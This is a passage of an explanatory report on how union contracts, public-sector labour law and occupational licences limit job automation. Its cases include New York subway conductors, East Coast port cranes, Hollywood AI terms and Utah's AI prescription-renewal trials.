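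State law makes that right unusually durable. New York bars transit workers from striking, and in return the Triborough Amendment keeps every term of an expired public-sector contract in force until the parties agree on a new one. A private employer can usually change the terms once a contract runs out, but the MTA has to keep them. Armlovich names one-person operation as one change the MTA therefore cannot impose.

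The contract already blocked new one-person trains, so the bill would have had little immediate effect on full-length lines. It would have mattered there only if Local 100 had later agreed to give up conductors or an arbitrator had allowed the MTA to remove them.

### Why one estimate is $10 million and another $442 million

Opponents of the bill cited both figures. Putting conductors back on trains that now run without them would cost $10 million a year, while taking conductors off all the other trains could save the MTA $442 million a year.

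Streetsblog NYC's *The Price Is Wrong* (2022), an article about the MTA's performance report, gave a third figure of $221 million a year in possible savings. The figure is Armlovich's, but the article named no source, so it looked like the MTA's own. Armlovich projected that the MTA would spend $442 million on subway conductors in 2024, assumed that it could remove half of them by then, and halved the total.

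| Annual amount | Change it measures | Conductors' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Conductors return to the existing one-person trains | about 70 added |
| $221 million | Half of all conductors go | 1,582 cut |
| $442 million | All conductors go | about 3,160 cut |

Armlovich's figures come to about $140,000 per post, including benefits. At that rate, Hochul's estimate of $10 million would pay for about 70 conductors, but the contract clause keeps the MTA from saving the cost of more than 3,000. Her estimate was therefore a fair measure of the bill's immediate cost, but it didn't reflect the much larger savings the bill might have blocked later.

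The $442 million is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it equals the whole projected conductor payroll, with nothing deducted for cameras, training, or the higher pay that lone operators would probably demand. Armlovich expected the equipment and training to be cheap, based on Chicago's experience, but he acknowledged that sharing gains with workers would reduce the savings. The estimate uses 2019 payrolls and pre-2021 budget plans, but campaigners were still quoting it in late 2025.

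The MTA might not remove every conductor even if the union allowed it. When it had the chance to negotiate, it asked to remove them from only two lines. In 2021 it was still citing riders and politicians as reasons to keep the second worker, which suggests that both groups would still press for one after a union concession. The authority would cut some posts, as it has on the shuttles and tried to do on the L and the 7. No one knows how many of the remaining 3,000 or so depend on the contract alone.

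Long trains spread a conductor's pay over more cars, as they do on freight railways, and New York's trains are also often full. The subway spent $1.91 per passenger in 2019, the lowest among the large American systems in the MTA's comparison, where the average was $3.28. The bill would have required conductors on the shortest trains, where each one serves the fewest people.

Crew size affects service as well as budgets. The Effective Transit Alliance cites the closure of a subway tunnel in 2023 and 2024, when the MTA wanted to run extra R trains but had too few operators. Retraining conductors as operators could relieve that kind of shortage, so keeping a second worker on each train may mean longer waits for riders.

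### The 2026 contract talks

The union and its allies in the legislature tried again after the veto. In Transport Workers Union's *Keep Conductors on New York City's Subway Trains* (2026), the union promised a new bill with amendments to meet Hochul's objections. If those amendments exempted the trains that already run with one person, they would remove most of the $10 million cost and the governor's simplest argument, while the law would still protect the other 3,000 posts. In Effective Transit Alliance's *An Open Letter Opposing the Renewed Legislative Push on Subway Staffing* (2026), signed on 1 April, Goldwyn and five advocacy groups asked legislators to leave crew sizes to the MTA's managers.

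Local 100's contract was due to expire on 15 May 2026, and the union expected the MTA to use the talks to seek more one-person trains, but the published disputes have been about other issues. The MTA's opening demands included raising workers' health care contributions from 2% to 12%, according to The Chief's *TWU leader threatens to block transit worker contract over concessions*. The MTA also made chronic absenteeism a central issue.

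Chiarello reached a tentative agreement in November, with raises of about 4% a year for two years and no increase in health contributions. On 20 November the union's executive committee overwhelmingly rejected it. Two union sources attributed the rejection to tougher penalties for absenteeism, according to The Chief's *Local 100 contract agreement with MTA rejected by union's executive committee*. Marc Kagan, a historian of Local 100, told the newspaper that no executive committee had rejected a president's agreement in the local's 92 years.

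The deal probably left the crew clause alone, since letting the MTA remove conductors would almost certainly have been a bigger grievance than absenteeism. The committee's vote was not final. Chiarello took the agreement to the larger executive board on 25 November, and only that board can decide whether to recommend it to the members. Samuelsen, who has been feuding with Chiarello, must also approve any contract in writing.

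A collapse of the deal would not hurt conductors in the meantime, because the expired terms stay in force. The MTA may even have helped protect them by focusing on health care and absenteeism, since each demand on those issues uses up bargaining power that could have gone toward changing crew size, much as in 2009.

### Cities that dropped the second worker

Paris moved to one-person trains in 1968 and began running Line 1 without a driver in the early 2010s. Lines 4 and 14 now run without drivers too. Line 1 dates from 1900 and has sharp curves, so old lines like it can reach grade 4. But Line 1 kept its drivers for more than forty years after Paris removed the second worker, so dropping conductors in New York would not necessarily mean that operators soon lose their jobs too.

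The other old American subways switched to one-person trains later than Paris. According to Reinvent Albany and its allies, Philadelphia switched in 1984, Chicago in 1998 and Boston in 2012. In the United States, only the New York subway and PATH, which links the city with New Jersey, still run with both a driver and a conductor. Washington, San Francisco and Atlanta have run one-person trains since their systems opened.

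Chicago gives the best indication of what New York could expect. Before converting to one-person crews, its transit agency forecast net savings of $13.8 million a year, about 9% of what it spent on operating trains. The operating cost of an hour of service then fell by 23% between 1997 and 1998. Armlovich thinks one-person crews plausibly accounted for a significant part of that drop, but a single year's figures cannot separate their effect from that of other changes. The agency cut conductor jobs through both attrition and layoffs, and kept a few conductors until 2000.

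New York might avoid layoffs by filling operators' jobs only with its own conductors. Armlovich counted 2,157 operators and conductors who would complete 25 years of service by the end of 2024. If they all left and conductors took the operators' places, the number of conductors would fall by more than half without layoffs. The plan depends on people retiring when they can, and it would close the better-paid job to outside applicants for years.

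Moving to grade 4 is a bigger investment with less certain returns. *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations (UTO) on Productivity and Efficiency*, a study of metros based on questionnaires and interviews, found that evidence on savings and service quality was scarce even as cities spent heavily on the technology.

### Does a conductor make the train safer?

A conductor could prevent harm by noticing a passenger caught in a door, helping to evacuate a train, or deterring crime. Each of these benefits needs separate evidence, and there is little data on any of them.

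Door safety is the strongest argument for a second worker, because checking the doors is the conductor's main job. In 2022 a Q train with a conductor aboard dragged a passenger to his death after his clothes caught in the doors. Manhattan Institute's *The $442 Million Question*, an opinion piece against the bill, contrasts this with a similar accident in London in 2018, which the passenger survived because the brakes engaged. Two accidents are too few to establish a rate, and the Q train death shows only that a conductor can miss a trapped passenger.

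The same article cites London's safety record, with no operator-related death since 1975, as evidence for one-person trains. But some London trains still had a second worker until the conversion was completed in 2000, about halfway through that period, so the record can't be credited to one-person operation alone. It better supports the weaker claim that a large, old and crowded system can drop the second worker without an obvious rise in deaths.

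The Effective Transit Alliance says one-person trains have run in New York since the 1990s without being implicated in safety problems. That is encouraging, but they have mostly been short trains, often running at quiet hours, when a lone operator has the least to watch. Their record is weak evidence that one person could safely run a ten-car train at rush hour.

The union's argument about evacuation is stronger than its argument about doors. The subway's busiest trains have averaged about 1,750 passengers, and if one stops in a tunnel without a conductor, the operator is the only worker aboard. Rasheta Bunting, a blind rider whom the union quotes, has three times been on trains that had to be evacuated between stations, after a blackout, a derailment and a death on the track. Automated lines have to send staff to the train. Whether that takes dangerously long depends on the distance to the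 next station and how many staff are on duty, so a city that removes its conductors can restore some of the lost protection by putting more people in stations.

The argument that conductors reduce crime has weakened as the job has changed. Conductors once walked through the cars among passengers, but they now work from a closed cab, and riders on new trains can call the operator with a button. Uniformed conductors in the middle of the train may still reassure people, whether or not they reduce crime. Dustin Jones, who uses a wheelchair, told the union that for fifteen years he has ridden only in the conductor's car, because he can knock on the window if something goes wrong.

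The union's poll of 1,517 transit riders in February 2026 measured this kind of feeling. It found that 87% supported a law requiring two-person crews and 86% believed that conductors deter crime, but only 61% opposed moving to one-person crews. At least a quarter of the sample therefore supported the law without saying they opposed one-person crews, which suggests that the wording of the questions affected the answers. Almost half of those polled lived outside New York City. Samuelsen said openly that he gives little weight to other kinds of evidence: "It doesn't really matter to us what the data shows." He maintained that a conductor makes trips "visibly safer".

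A proper test would compare injuries per passenger on the same lines before and after conversion to one-person operation, and account for new cameras, trains and platform doors. Chicago, Boston and London all made this change, so the data may exist. Neither side in New York has produced such a comparison, so the subway's regulators are about as poorly informed as those who wrote the freight crew rule.

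Much of the danger on a subway is on the tracks, where a conductor can do little to prevent deaths. More than 400 people died by suicide on New York's subway tracks between 2008 and 2021, according to the Manhattan Institute. In Seoul, which installed doors along its platform edges, subway deaths fell from 70 in 2003 to 2 in 2010. Other factors may have contributed to that fall, but the doors keep people off the tracks, and a conductor usually can't react before the train arrives.

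## Labour agreements: how unions bargain over machines

A contract clause has done more than any finding about safety to keep conductors on New York's subway trains. Dockworkers, hotel staff, screenwriters and actors have also won clauses about technology, but most of these are weaker, and some only require the employer to talk to the union.

### Where a union's power comes from

American law requires an employer to bargain in good faith with its workers' union over pay, hours and working conditions, but it does not require either side to agree. An employer can reject every union proposal about a machine and eventually introduce it, unless the union can make that costly or an existing contract forbids it.

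Crystal Braunwarth of the British Columbia Federation of Labour told Phan Nay (2026), in *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?*, that some employers were "flat out refusing to bargain AI language" because the technology was too new and moving too fast. She countered that the province's film technicians already have a contract that defines AI and protects them from some of its effects.

Unions usually put pressure on employers who refuse their demands by striking. In October 2024 about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), the dockworkers' union on the East and Gulf Coasts, walked out for three days. They won a tentative deal on wages, but Fortune (2024) reported that automation was still unresolved. The raise depended on settling that issue by 15 January, so the union also stood to lose if talks failed.

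Where the law forbids strikes, an arbitrator typically sets the terms if talks fail. Many contracts also send disputes about new machines to arbitration, so the employer cannot simply refuse the union's demands, but the union cannot veto the machines.

Finally, unions gain power from clauses that outlast their contracts. New York law keeps the terms of transit workers' expired contracts in force, but private-sector unions have to bargain for this continuity. USMX's *Memorandum of Settlement* (2025), the deal that ended the dock dispute, kept every term of the 2018 port contract that it did not change. Once a union has won a clause that carries over in this way, employers have to offer something in return for removing it.

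### What the clauses do

| Type of clause | Example | Effect on posts |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a machine | No remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes at East and Gulf Coast ports until the contract ends in 2030 | Keeps the posts the machine would replace, until the ban ends |
| Fixed staffing | One operator for each new yard crane while a terminal serves ships and trucks together | Holds r, the number of workers per machine, at 1 in those hours |
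| Notice or consent | Up to six months' notice of new technology in many unionised hotels, followed by bargaining | Keeps none by itself, but gives the union time |
| Protection for current workers | Severance pay and recall rights for displaced hotel workers | Compensates people; the posts can still go |
| Shared savings | A charge of $1 a ton on containers that dockworkers did not pack | Keeps none directly, but makes the new method dearer |

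A single agreement often combines several of these. In 2018, when contracts covering nearly 100,000 hotel workers were about to expire, the union UNITE HERE sought a right to bargain over technology in the middle of a contract, instead of trying to name every machine in advance. The clause it won covers robots, software and AI, and applies whether a technology replaces work or only changes it. Management must give notice, explain what the technology does and negotiate before using it. New jobs the technology creates stay in the union. According to *UNITE HERE report shows workers can take on tech giants and win* (Harrison, 2026), technology was the last issue settled in a Marriott strike of more than 100 days, and about two-thirds of the union's members now have such rights.

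Harrison also describes how, when casinos in Las Vegas installed automatic drink dispensers, cocktail servers documented the bartending work they were still doing. No clause had banned the dispensers, but the union won the largest arbitration awards in its history, which wiped out the savings from using them. This account comes from a left-wing newspaper summarising the union's own report, so it probably leaves out the cases the union lost.

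Clauses that don't mention technology can matter as much as those that do. The Canadian Union of Public Employees tells its branches that no single AI clause can protect workers, and suggests using existing bans on contracting out to stop employers from handing union work to software. It is uncertain whether an arbitrator would treat software as a contractor.

### What the port contract allows

The port contract runs from October 2024 to September 2030 and covers container terminals from Maine to Texas. The ILA had said it would not accept automation or semi-automation. Its president, Harold Daggett, then announced that the contract gave "full protections against automation", according to The Maritime Executive.

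The text gives less than that. The United States Maritime Alliance (USMX) bargains for the shipping lines and terminal operators, and its *Master Contract* (2026) bars "fully-automated" terminals and equipment. But it defines the term as "devoid of human interaction". A terminal with one remote assistant for every 40 machines, roughly Waymo's ratio for its robotaxis, would arguably be allowed. Without its other terms, the contract would have protected very few jobs.

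Two narrower rules do more to protect jobs. The first forbids remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, the large cranes that lift containers on and off ships. This ban protects jobs indirectly. A remote crane still needs an operator, but one remote operator could in principle run several cranes.

The other rule covers the gantry cranes that stack containers in the yard. Terminals may buy new ones and run them remotely, but an ILA operator must control the vertical and horizontal movement of cargo when the crane serves a ship or a truck. When a terminal serves both at once, it needs at least one operator per crane. When it serves only ships, local negotiators set the number, and the ILA and USMX must approve it. Rail-mounted yard cranes that were already in use keep their existing staffing.

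If one person could safely run four yard cranes, the rule would account for three of every four operators' posts in busy hours and possibly none in quieter hours, depending on the local deal. The contract's requirement for an operator's control refers to ships and trucks, so whether it covers cranes that are only rearranging containers inside a stack is open to dispute.

Employers can still gain from cranes that save no labour. The contract allows terminals to "densify and grow", and rail-mounted cranes can pack containers closely, which matters where a port has no more land. In an appendix, the two sides say that operators with cameras and sensors can work with gaps of two inches and a precision "comparable to automation". If they are right, a terminal that follows the staffing rule pays more in wages but can pack containers just as closely. They give no figures for speed or cost.

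For other new technology, the contract sets a timetable instead of a staffing level:

1. The employer writes to a joint technology committee and the local union, describing the equipment, its effects and the proposed staffing.
2. Local negotiators have 120 days to reach an agreement.
3. If they fail, the committee has 30 days to settle what remains.
4. If the committee fails too, the dispute goes to arbitration within another 30 days, and the arbitrator must rule within 30 days of the end of the case.

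This adds up to about 210 days, plus the time the hearing takes, and either side can refuse an extension. The ILA can therefore influence how most new technology is staffed and delay it for perhaps eight or nine months, but cannot block it. The arbitrator has little guidance beyond the principle that management must protect the workforce while improving safety and productivity.

The employer also cannot buy the equipment until the process is over. Dennis Daggett, the union's executive vice-president, presented this early consultation as one of the contract's gains, according to Supply Chain Dive. Terminals can no longer use the familiar tactic of buying a machine first and then arguing that refusing it would waste the money.

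An employer that breaks the technology rules owes $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is about the straight-time pay of 32 full-time dockworkers at the top rate of $54 an hour. An employer whose machine replaced 100 people would save more in wages than it paid in fines. The stronger sanction is that the union may withhold labour if the employer refuses to acknowledge the violation.

The contract's technology article requires the employer to identify any new work and agree on staffing with the union, and commits both sides to developing a way to audit the jobs created. It does not require ports to hire new workers whenever they introduce technology, although an anonymous source told Fortune (2025) in January that they would have to. The agreed staffing level could be lower than the old one. Dock unions have accepted cuts before, and the contract preserves reductions of two workers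 per ship gang in 1996 and one more in 1998.

Without these clauses, employers would probably cut some posts, though neither side has published a credible estimate of how many. Port operators argue that American ports are falling behind more automated ones in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore (Fortune, 2025). The pay deal gives them more reason to automate, because it raises the top rate from $39 to $63 an hour over the contract, adding about $50,000 a year to the straight-time cost of a full-time post. The bans last only for "the term of this Master Contract", so the ILA will have to defend them in 2030, when its members will be much more expensive to employ.

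### Sixty years of container royalties

The same contract includes a much older settlement over new technology. The shipping container let workers pack cargo in warehouses away from the pier, where employers did not have to use ILA labour. In November 1960 an arbitration board chaired by Emanuel Stein ordered payments into a fund for each ton packed or unpacked that way.

The board tied the rate to how far the ship had been adapted to containers. The rate was 35 cents a ton for conventional ships, 70 cents for partly converted ones, and $1 for ships with more than two hatches or 40% of their cargo space converted. From October 1961, either side could seek a new rate by showing that containers' effect on employment had changed. The union's member of the board dissented from the amounts, and another member dissented from backdating them.

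Employers could adopt the container as long as they paid. They still pay the 1960 charge, and they added two more charges of $1 a ton each, in 1971 and 1977. The 1960 and 1977 charges fund cash payments to dockworkers, and the 1971 charge pays for health care. Few if any of the people who now receive the money can have lost work to the container in the 1960s, so the original compensation has become an ordinary part of dock pay. Inflation has eroded most of the value of each dollar, but the total collected grows with the amount of cargo, which gives dockworkers a stake in busier ports.

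### Screenwriters and actors

Screenwriters won their first AI terms in 2023, in a deal that ended a 148-day strike (DLA Piper, 2023). One term requires studios to disclose any use of AI in material they give to writers (The A.V. Club, *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*).

The Writers Guild of America's 2026 memorandum of agreement (WGA, 2026) keeps those terms until May 2030. It now also requires a studio to tell the guild in writing when it licenses scripts to an outside company to train a commercial AI system that the public can use. If the guild asks, the studio must meet to discuss the licence, including payment to writers, "if any". Studios must also meet the guild at least twice a year, on request, to discuss their own use of generative AI.

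The new clause neither stops a studio from selling such a licence nor sets a price for it. A studio also doesn't have to give notice if it trains a private system for itself or licenses scripts to an affiliated company. The WGA had other priorities in the talks. It describes its health fund as a key focus and projects at least $321 million in additional contributions over four years. Members approved the deal with 90% in favour.

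A staffing rule elsewhere in the agreement may keep more writers employed than the AI article does. It requires some television series to employ two writers during production in addition to the showrunner. From 2027 it will apply to more pay-television and streaming shows. The required number doesn't depend on what software the writers use, but a studio can still make fewer series.

Actors have a more direct restriction. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, distinguishes digital copies of real actors from "synthetic performers", which TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* describes as created completely by generative AI. The new agreement runs from July 2026 to June 2030. In it, producers state that they "do not intend" to give a synthetic performer a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film, according to Screen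 Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026).

A statement of intent is weaker than a prohibition, but the agreement also provides for arbitration. Union leaders expect this to limit synthetic performers to a few edge cases, RedShark News (2026) reports. The outcome depends largely on how arbitrators interpret "value". The test refers to value to the film, so a producer who only wants to save an actor's fee should fail it. A producer who argues that the synthetic performer can do something no actor could has a better chance, and that argument will become easier to make as the software improves.

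### A request for notice in Ontario's hospitals

The Ontario Public Service Employees Union asked for much less than the dockworkers or actors. In a dispute covering 14,000 allied health and paramedical staff at 57 hospitals, it wanted the hospitals to notify it whenever they anticipated using AI. On 17 August 2026 a three-member arbitration board rejected the request, holding that the existing article on technological change was broad enough to cover AI, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026).

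The union did not get the clause it wanted, but it can now cite the ruling when a hospital claims that the old article doesn't cover AI. Existing clauses may still apply later and less often than the proposed one would have. A common hospital clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Technological Clause in Contracts* requires notice of changes that the hospital "has decided to introduce" and that will significantly change employees' status. If the Ontario article has similar wording, a hospital could test and choose a system before telling the union, which would then have little chance to influence the choice.

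The case also shows what a union loses when it cannot strike. Ontario's hospital arbitrators consider what comparable workplaces have agreed and whether the party seeking a change has shown a need for it, according to Mathews Dinsdale's *HLDAA Interest Arbitration* (2026), a summary by a law firm that acts for employers. They also try to replicate the bargain the parties would have reached on their own. These tests favour familiar terms, because a union seeking a new AI clause has few comparable contracts to point to and may struggle to show a need until the technology has affected its members. The Ontario Nurses' Association, a separate union, began a constitutional challenge in September to the law that denies hospital staff the right to strike, according to its announcement, *ONA serves province, advancing Charter fight for nurses' bargaining rights* (2026).

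### What it is worth to buy out a post

Take the machine from the earlier example, which saves $60,000 a year by replacing a $100,000 worker at a cost of $40,000. If the union can delay it for five years, adopting it immediately is worth the present value of five years' savings. At 5% interest, this is:

60,000 × (1 − 1.05⁻⁵) ÷ 0.05 ≈ $260,000

The employer would gain from any buyout below that sum. The least a worker would accept depends on what they could earn elsewhere. Someone who would move to a job paying $70,000 loses $30,000 a year, or about $130,000 over the five years. Any payment between $130,000 and $260,000 leaves both better off. Years after the fifth don't count, because without a deal the machine would arrive then anyway.

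| Delay the union can impose | Most the employer would pay | Least this worker would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about $34,000 | about $17,000 |
| 1 year | about $57,000 | about $29,000 |
| 5 years | about $260,000 | about $130,000 |
| 10 years | about $463,000 | about $232,000 |

The longer a clause can delay a machine, the more money is at stake and the more the clause is worth to the union. The ports' procedure for new technology lasts about seven months before any hearing, so it gives the ILA far less to bargain with than its six-year ban on remote ship-to-shore cranes.

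If the employer and the worker use the same interest rate and period, a buyout can work only if the worker could earn more elsewhere than the machine costs, which in this example is $40,000 a year. The employer gains the wage minus the cost of the machine, and the worker loses the wage minus the pay in the next job, so a higher wage raises the gain and the loss equally. A worker with no other prospects loses $433,000 over five years, which is more than the employer would agree to pay. Deals are therefore easier when machines are cheaper and other jobs are available.

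This sum counts only the income a job provides. Workers who also value the job itself, or the place where they live, will ask for more. Those close to retirement may ask for less, since they have fewer years of wages to lose.

Employers sometimes prefer to keep surplus workers rather than buy them out. A buyout has to be paid immediately, while wages are spread over years and stop as people retire. A growing business may also need the workers elsewhere, and keeping them may be cheaper than a strike. Union leaders have a reason to accept such a deal too, because the members who vote on it keep their jobs, and the people who would have been hired later have no vote.

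### When such deals fail

The two sides may disagree about how long the union can hold out. If the employer in the example expected to win in arbitration after one year, it would offer no more than $57,000, while a worker who expected five years of protection would refuse anything under $130,000. Each could be acting reasonably on its own forecast, but they would not reach an agreement. New York's transit authority rejected a cheap deal over conductors partly because it expected better terms. Fast-moving technology makes forecasts less certain, and employers who refuse to discuss AI until it changes less quickly may be hoping their position will improve.

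A deal can also fail because one side doesn't trust the other to keep it. A union that gives up a staffing rule may be unable to get it back if the promised retraining or new jobs never arrive. To address this, the port contract lets the ILA demand an outside audit of new technology by an auditor both sides choose. Workers may still prefer a fixed staffing number, because anyone can check it by counting the people on a crane.

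Money may also go to the wrong people. A higher hourly rate for everyone does little for the few workers whose jobs disappear, and if they are concentrated in one local branch, there may be enough of them there to vote down the agreement. Severance pay and retraining help them more directly but offer nothing to the majority, whose votes union leaders also need.

Competition from firms outside the agreement limits every kind of deal. By the 2012 port contract, carriers on most routes owed combined charges of $5.10 on each ton of cargo, including the container royalties. From January 2015 the ILA and the employers cut this to 55 cents for Caribbean cargo through certain southern ports, because the full charge made it harder for carriers using union labour to compete on some routes. The cut of almost 90% suggests that a union can claim little of the savings once customers have a cheaper alternative.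 On most other routes, a shipping line cannot escape the charge by switching to a nearby port, because the contract covers the coast from Maine to Texas.

Most American workers have no union to bargain for them. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published in November 2026, urges lawmakers to pass bills such as the PRO Act. But wider membership would not by itself give new unions the dockworkers' bargaining power. A strike at a container port stops cargo that is hard to reroute, while a company whose work can be sent over the internet may be able to move it to an office or machine that no union contract covers.

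## Occupational licences: work that only a qualified person may do

A licensing law, unlike a union agreement, binds everyone who offers the service, including a software company that has never employed a doctor or a lawyer.

### How a licence shuts out software

A licensing law typically works in four steps. Illinois's 2025 law on therapy, the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, contains the first three.

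1. The law defines the practice. In Illinois, therapy means services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health.
2. It reserves the practice to licence holders. Nobody else in Illinois may provide or advertise therapy, "including through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence".
3. It punishes anyone else who does the work. Illinois can fine a person or company up to $10,000 per violation.
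4. It gives legal force only to a licence holder's decision. A pharmacist, for example, normally needs an order from a licensed prescriber before handing over a prescription drug.

Requiring a licensed person's signature can keep a machine from doing a job even where the state rarely fines anyone for unlicensed work. A company that issued prescriptions written by software might risk the fine, but pharmacies would still refuse to fill them without a valid signature.

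Software cannot hold a licence itself. Language models have been passing law and medical exams for years, but the Illinois act defines a licensed professional as "an individual", and professions commonly also require a degree, supervised practice and good character. Professions also rely on being able to discipline their members. A board can end the career of a therapist who harms a client, but if it banned a program, the maker could sell a similar one under another name.

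Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, made much the same argument to Utah's regulators: "No software application holds a medical license." That is true because of how legislators wrote the laws, and it doesn't show that a program gives worse advice. A legislature could create a licence for software, with its own tests, insurance and a power to withdraw the product from sale.

### Legal advice

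American states restrict the practice of law to licensed lawyers, and many treat unauthorised practice as a crime. Anyone may publish general information about the law, but applying it to a particular person's situation usually counts as practising law. A chatbot can easily do this when a tenant pastes in an eviction notice.

AI already does much of the work behind a lawyer's advice, such as research, contract review and drafting. Ravindran and colleagues report that research tools have reduced this work for paralegals and new associates at large Indian firms. The licence doesn't protect those tasks from automation, because a lawyer may delegate them but remains responsible for the result. In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented.

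In American federal courts, licensing protects lawyers' work for companies better than their work for individuals, many of whom could not have paid a lawyer anyway. A lawyer must sign each filing, unless the party has no lawyer and signs personally. An individual can therefore file a document that AI wrote, but a company generally has to appear through a lawyer.

Regulators can also act against legal software without using licensing rules. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, finalised an order requiring DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", to pay $193,000. The agency objected that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. A company that had done such tests could still sell its product under an order of this kind, but not under a ban on unauthorised practice.

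### Company audits

In India, AI tools now read invoices, reconcile bank records, classify ledger entries and fill in tax returns. According to Ravindran and colleagues, chartered accountants are left largely with checking and signing. The reports of time savings come from software vendors. AI-drafted accounts, however accurate, don't meet a company's legal duty until a chartered accountant certifies them.

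Some companies would probably buy an audit even if no law required it, because banks and investors often want an independent check on a company's figures. They might accept a check by software if they trusted it. The licence matters most for companies whose lenders would not ask for an audit, or would accept a cheaper one.

India's Companies Act of 2013 also limits how many companies one auditor can sign for, generally to twenty at a time, not counting small companies and most private ones. If software allowed one person to check the accounts of 200 large companies, the licence alone would let that person sign for all of them, but the cap would still require ten auditors, much as a crew rule requires a minimum number of workers on a train.

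### Therapy in Illinois

The Illinois act lets AI do some parts of a therapist's work but not others. Software may schedule appointments, handle billing, prepare therapy notes and, subject to the therapist's review, look for trends in anonymised client data. If it works from a recording or transcript of a session, the client must first consent in writing. Software may also draft a treatment plan, but the therapist must review and approve it.

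However, the therapist may not let AI detect a client's emotions, make therapeutic decisions on its own or hold a therapeutic conversation with a client. The act's provision on treatment plans is much like a sign-off rule, but its ban on AI conversations is like a crew rule because it requires a person in every session.

Even so, the number of therapists could fall. Suppose a therapist works 40 hours a week, 25 in sessions and 15 on notes and paperwork. If software cuts the paperwork to 5 hours, the same therapist can hold 35 hours of sessions, and about seven therapists can hold as many sessions as ten did before. But if therapy gets cheaper or waiting lists get shorter, more clients may come forward, and all ten could keep their jobs.

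The act may protect therapists more from products sold as therapy than from general chatbots. It exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, and it defines therapeutic communication as taking place "in a clinical or professional setting". Someone who describes a panic attack to a general chatbot at home may get reassurance and advice that the act would forbid an AI therapist to give.

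Utah, by contrast, passed a law in 2025 that allows mental health chatbots but limits what they may do with personal information and requires them to disclose that they are AI. Comparing therapists' employment in Utah and Illinois could eventually show how many jobs Illinois's ban protects. If therapists in both states have long waiting lists, a difference may take years to appear.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

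Utah has also let a few companies use AI to prescribe. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend a state rule for one company if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. In January 2026 the state announced a trial with Doctronic, a health technology company, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The trial covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions.

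A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against a database, and the patient answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. The software can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the case to a doctor. It cannot change the dose, start a new drug or renew a controlled substance.

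Utah had to suspend rules that blocked the software. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* explains that existing statutes assume only licensed people prescribe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, lets the software send a renewal to a pharmacist. The state also promises not to punish this as unlicensed practice and relaxes some of its rules on remote care.

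The state also promises not to discipline doctors merely for serving as Doctronic's "named prescriber" on renewals that rely on the software, as long as they have no direct contact with the patient. The agreement thus keeps a doctor's name on the order without requiring a doctor to judge each case.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that a licensed physician approves every refill, either directly or through a protocol that physicians set for the software. It adds that the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched", but this is hard to reconcile with a promise not to enforce some of those standards.

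Doctors check less as the trial goes on. Under the original agreement, a doctor had to approve every renewal in advance for the first 250 patients. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor would review every renewal afterwards, and from then on only 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Utah later tightened the first stage by requiring Doctronic to complete 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs before that group can move to the next stage. Utah also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms.

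In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Doctors therefore disagreed with six or seven proposed renewals per 100 requests. The sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. The disagreement rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how often two doctors would disagree about the same cases.

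About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as posing moderate risk at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

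In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the trial's immediate suspension. It had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. The board argued that a clinician must reassess the patient for each refill, and that patients who keep getting refills without being reassessed may stay on outdated treatment for years. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill.

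Doctronic, by contrast, says in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the software's questions may be more thorough than the check they replace. This doesn't necessarily contradict the board, which was describing what should happen at a renewal. A fair trial would compare the software with ordinary renewals as well as with those done by a careful doctor.

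The trial went ahead, and Utah has since approved others. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes an agreement with a company called Legion that covers only psychiatric drugs. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that in the autumn Nolla Health began a year-long trial in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne creams. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, though the state's description of such trials calls for two doctors. For the next 500 patients, the software prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily.

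These exceptions are still temporary. Doctronic's first 12-month term ran until October 2026, and the state must approve any extension. Utah also cannot waive federal law. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. A company that relies on that signal could lose its business if the FDA changed its position.

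### Why economists disagree about licences

The usual argument for licensing is that customers cannot easily judge quality. It is strongest where they cannot judge quality even after the work is done, as can happen with medical treatment. Carl Shapiro's 1986 article on occupational licensing adds an argument about training, which buyers often cannot see either.

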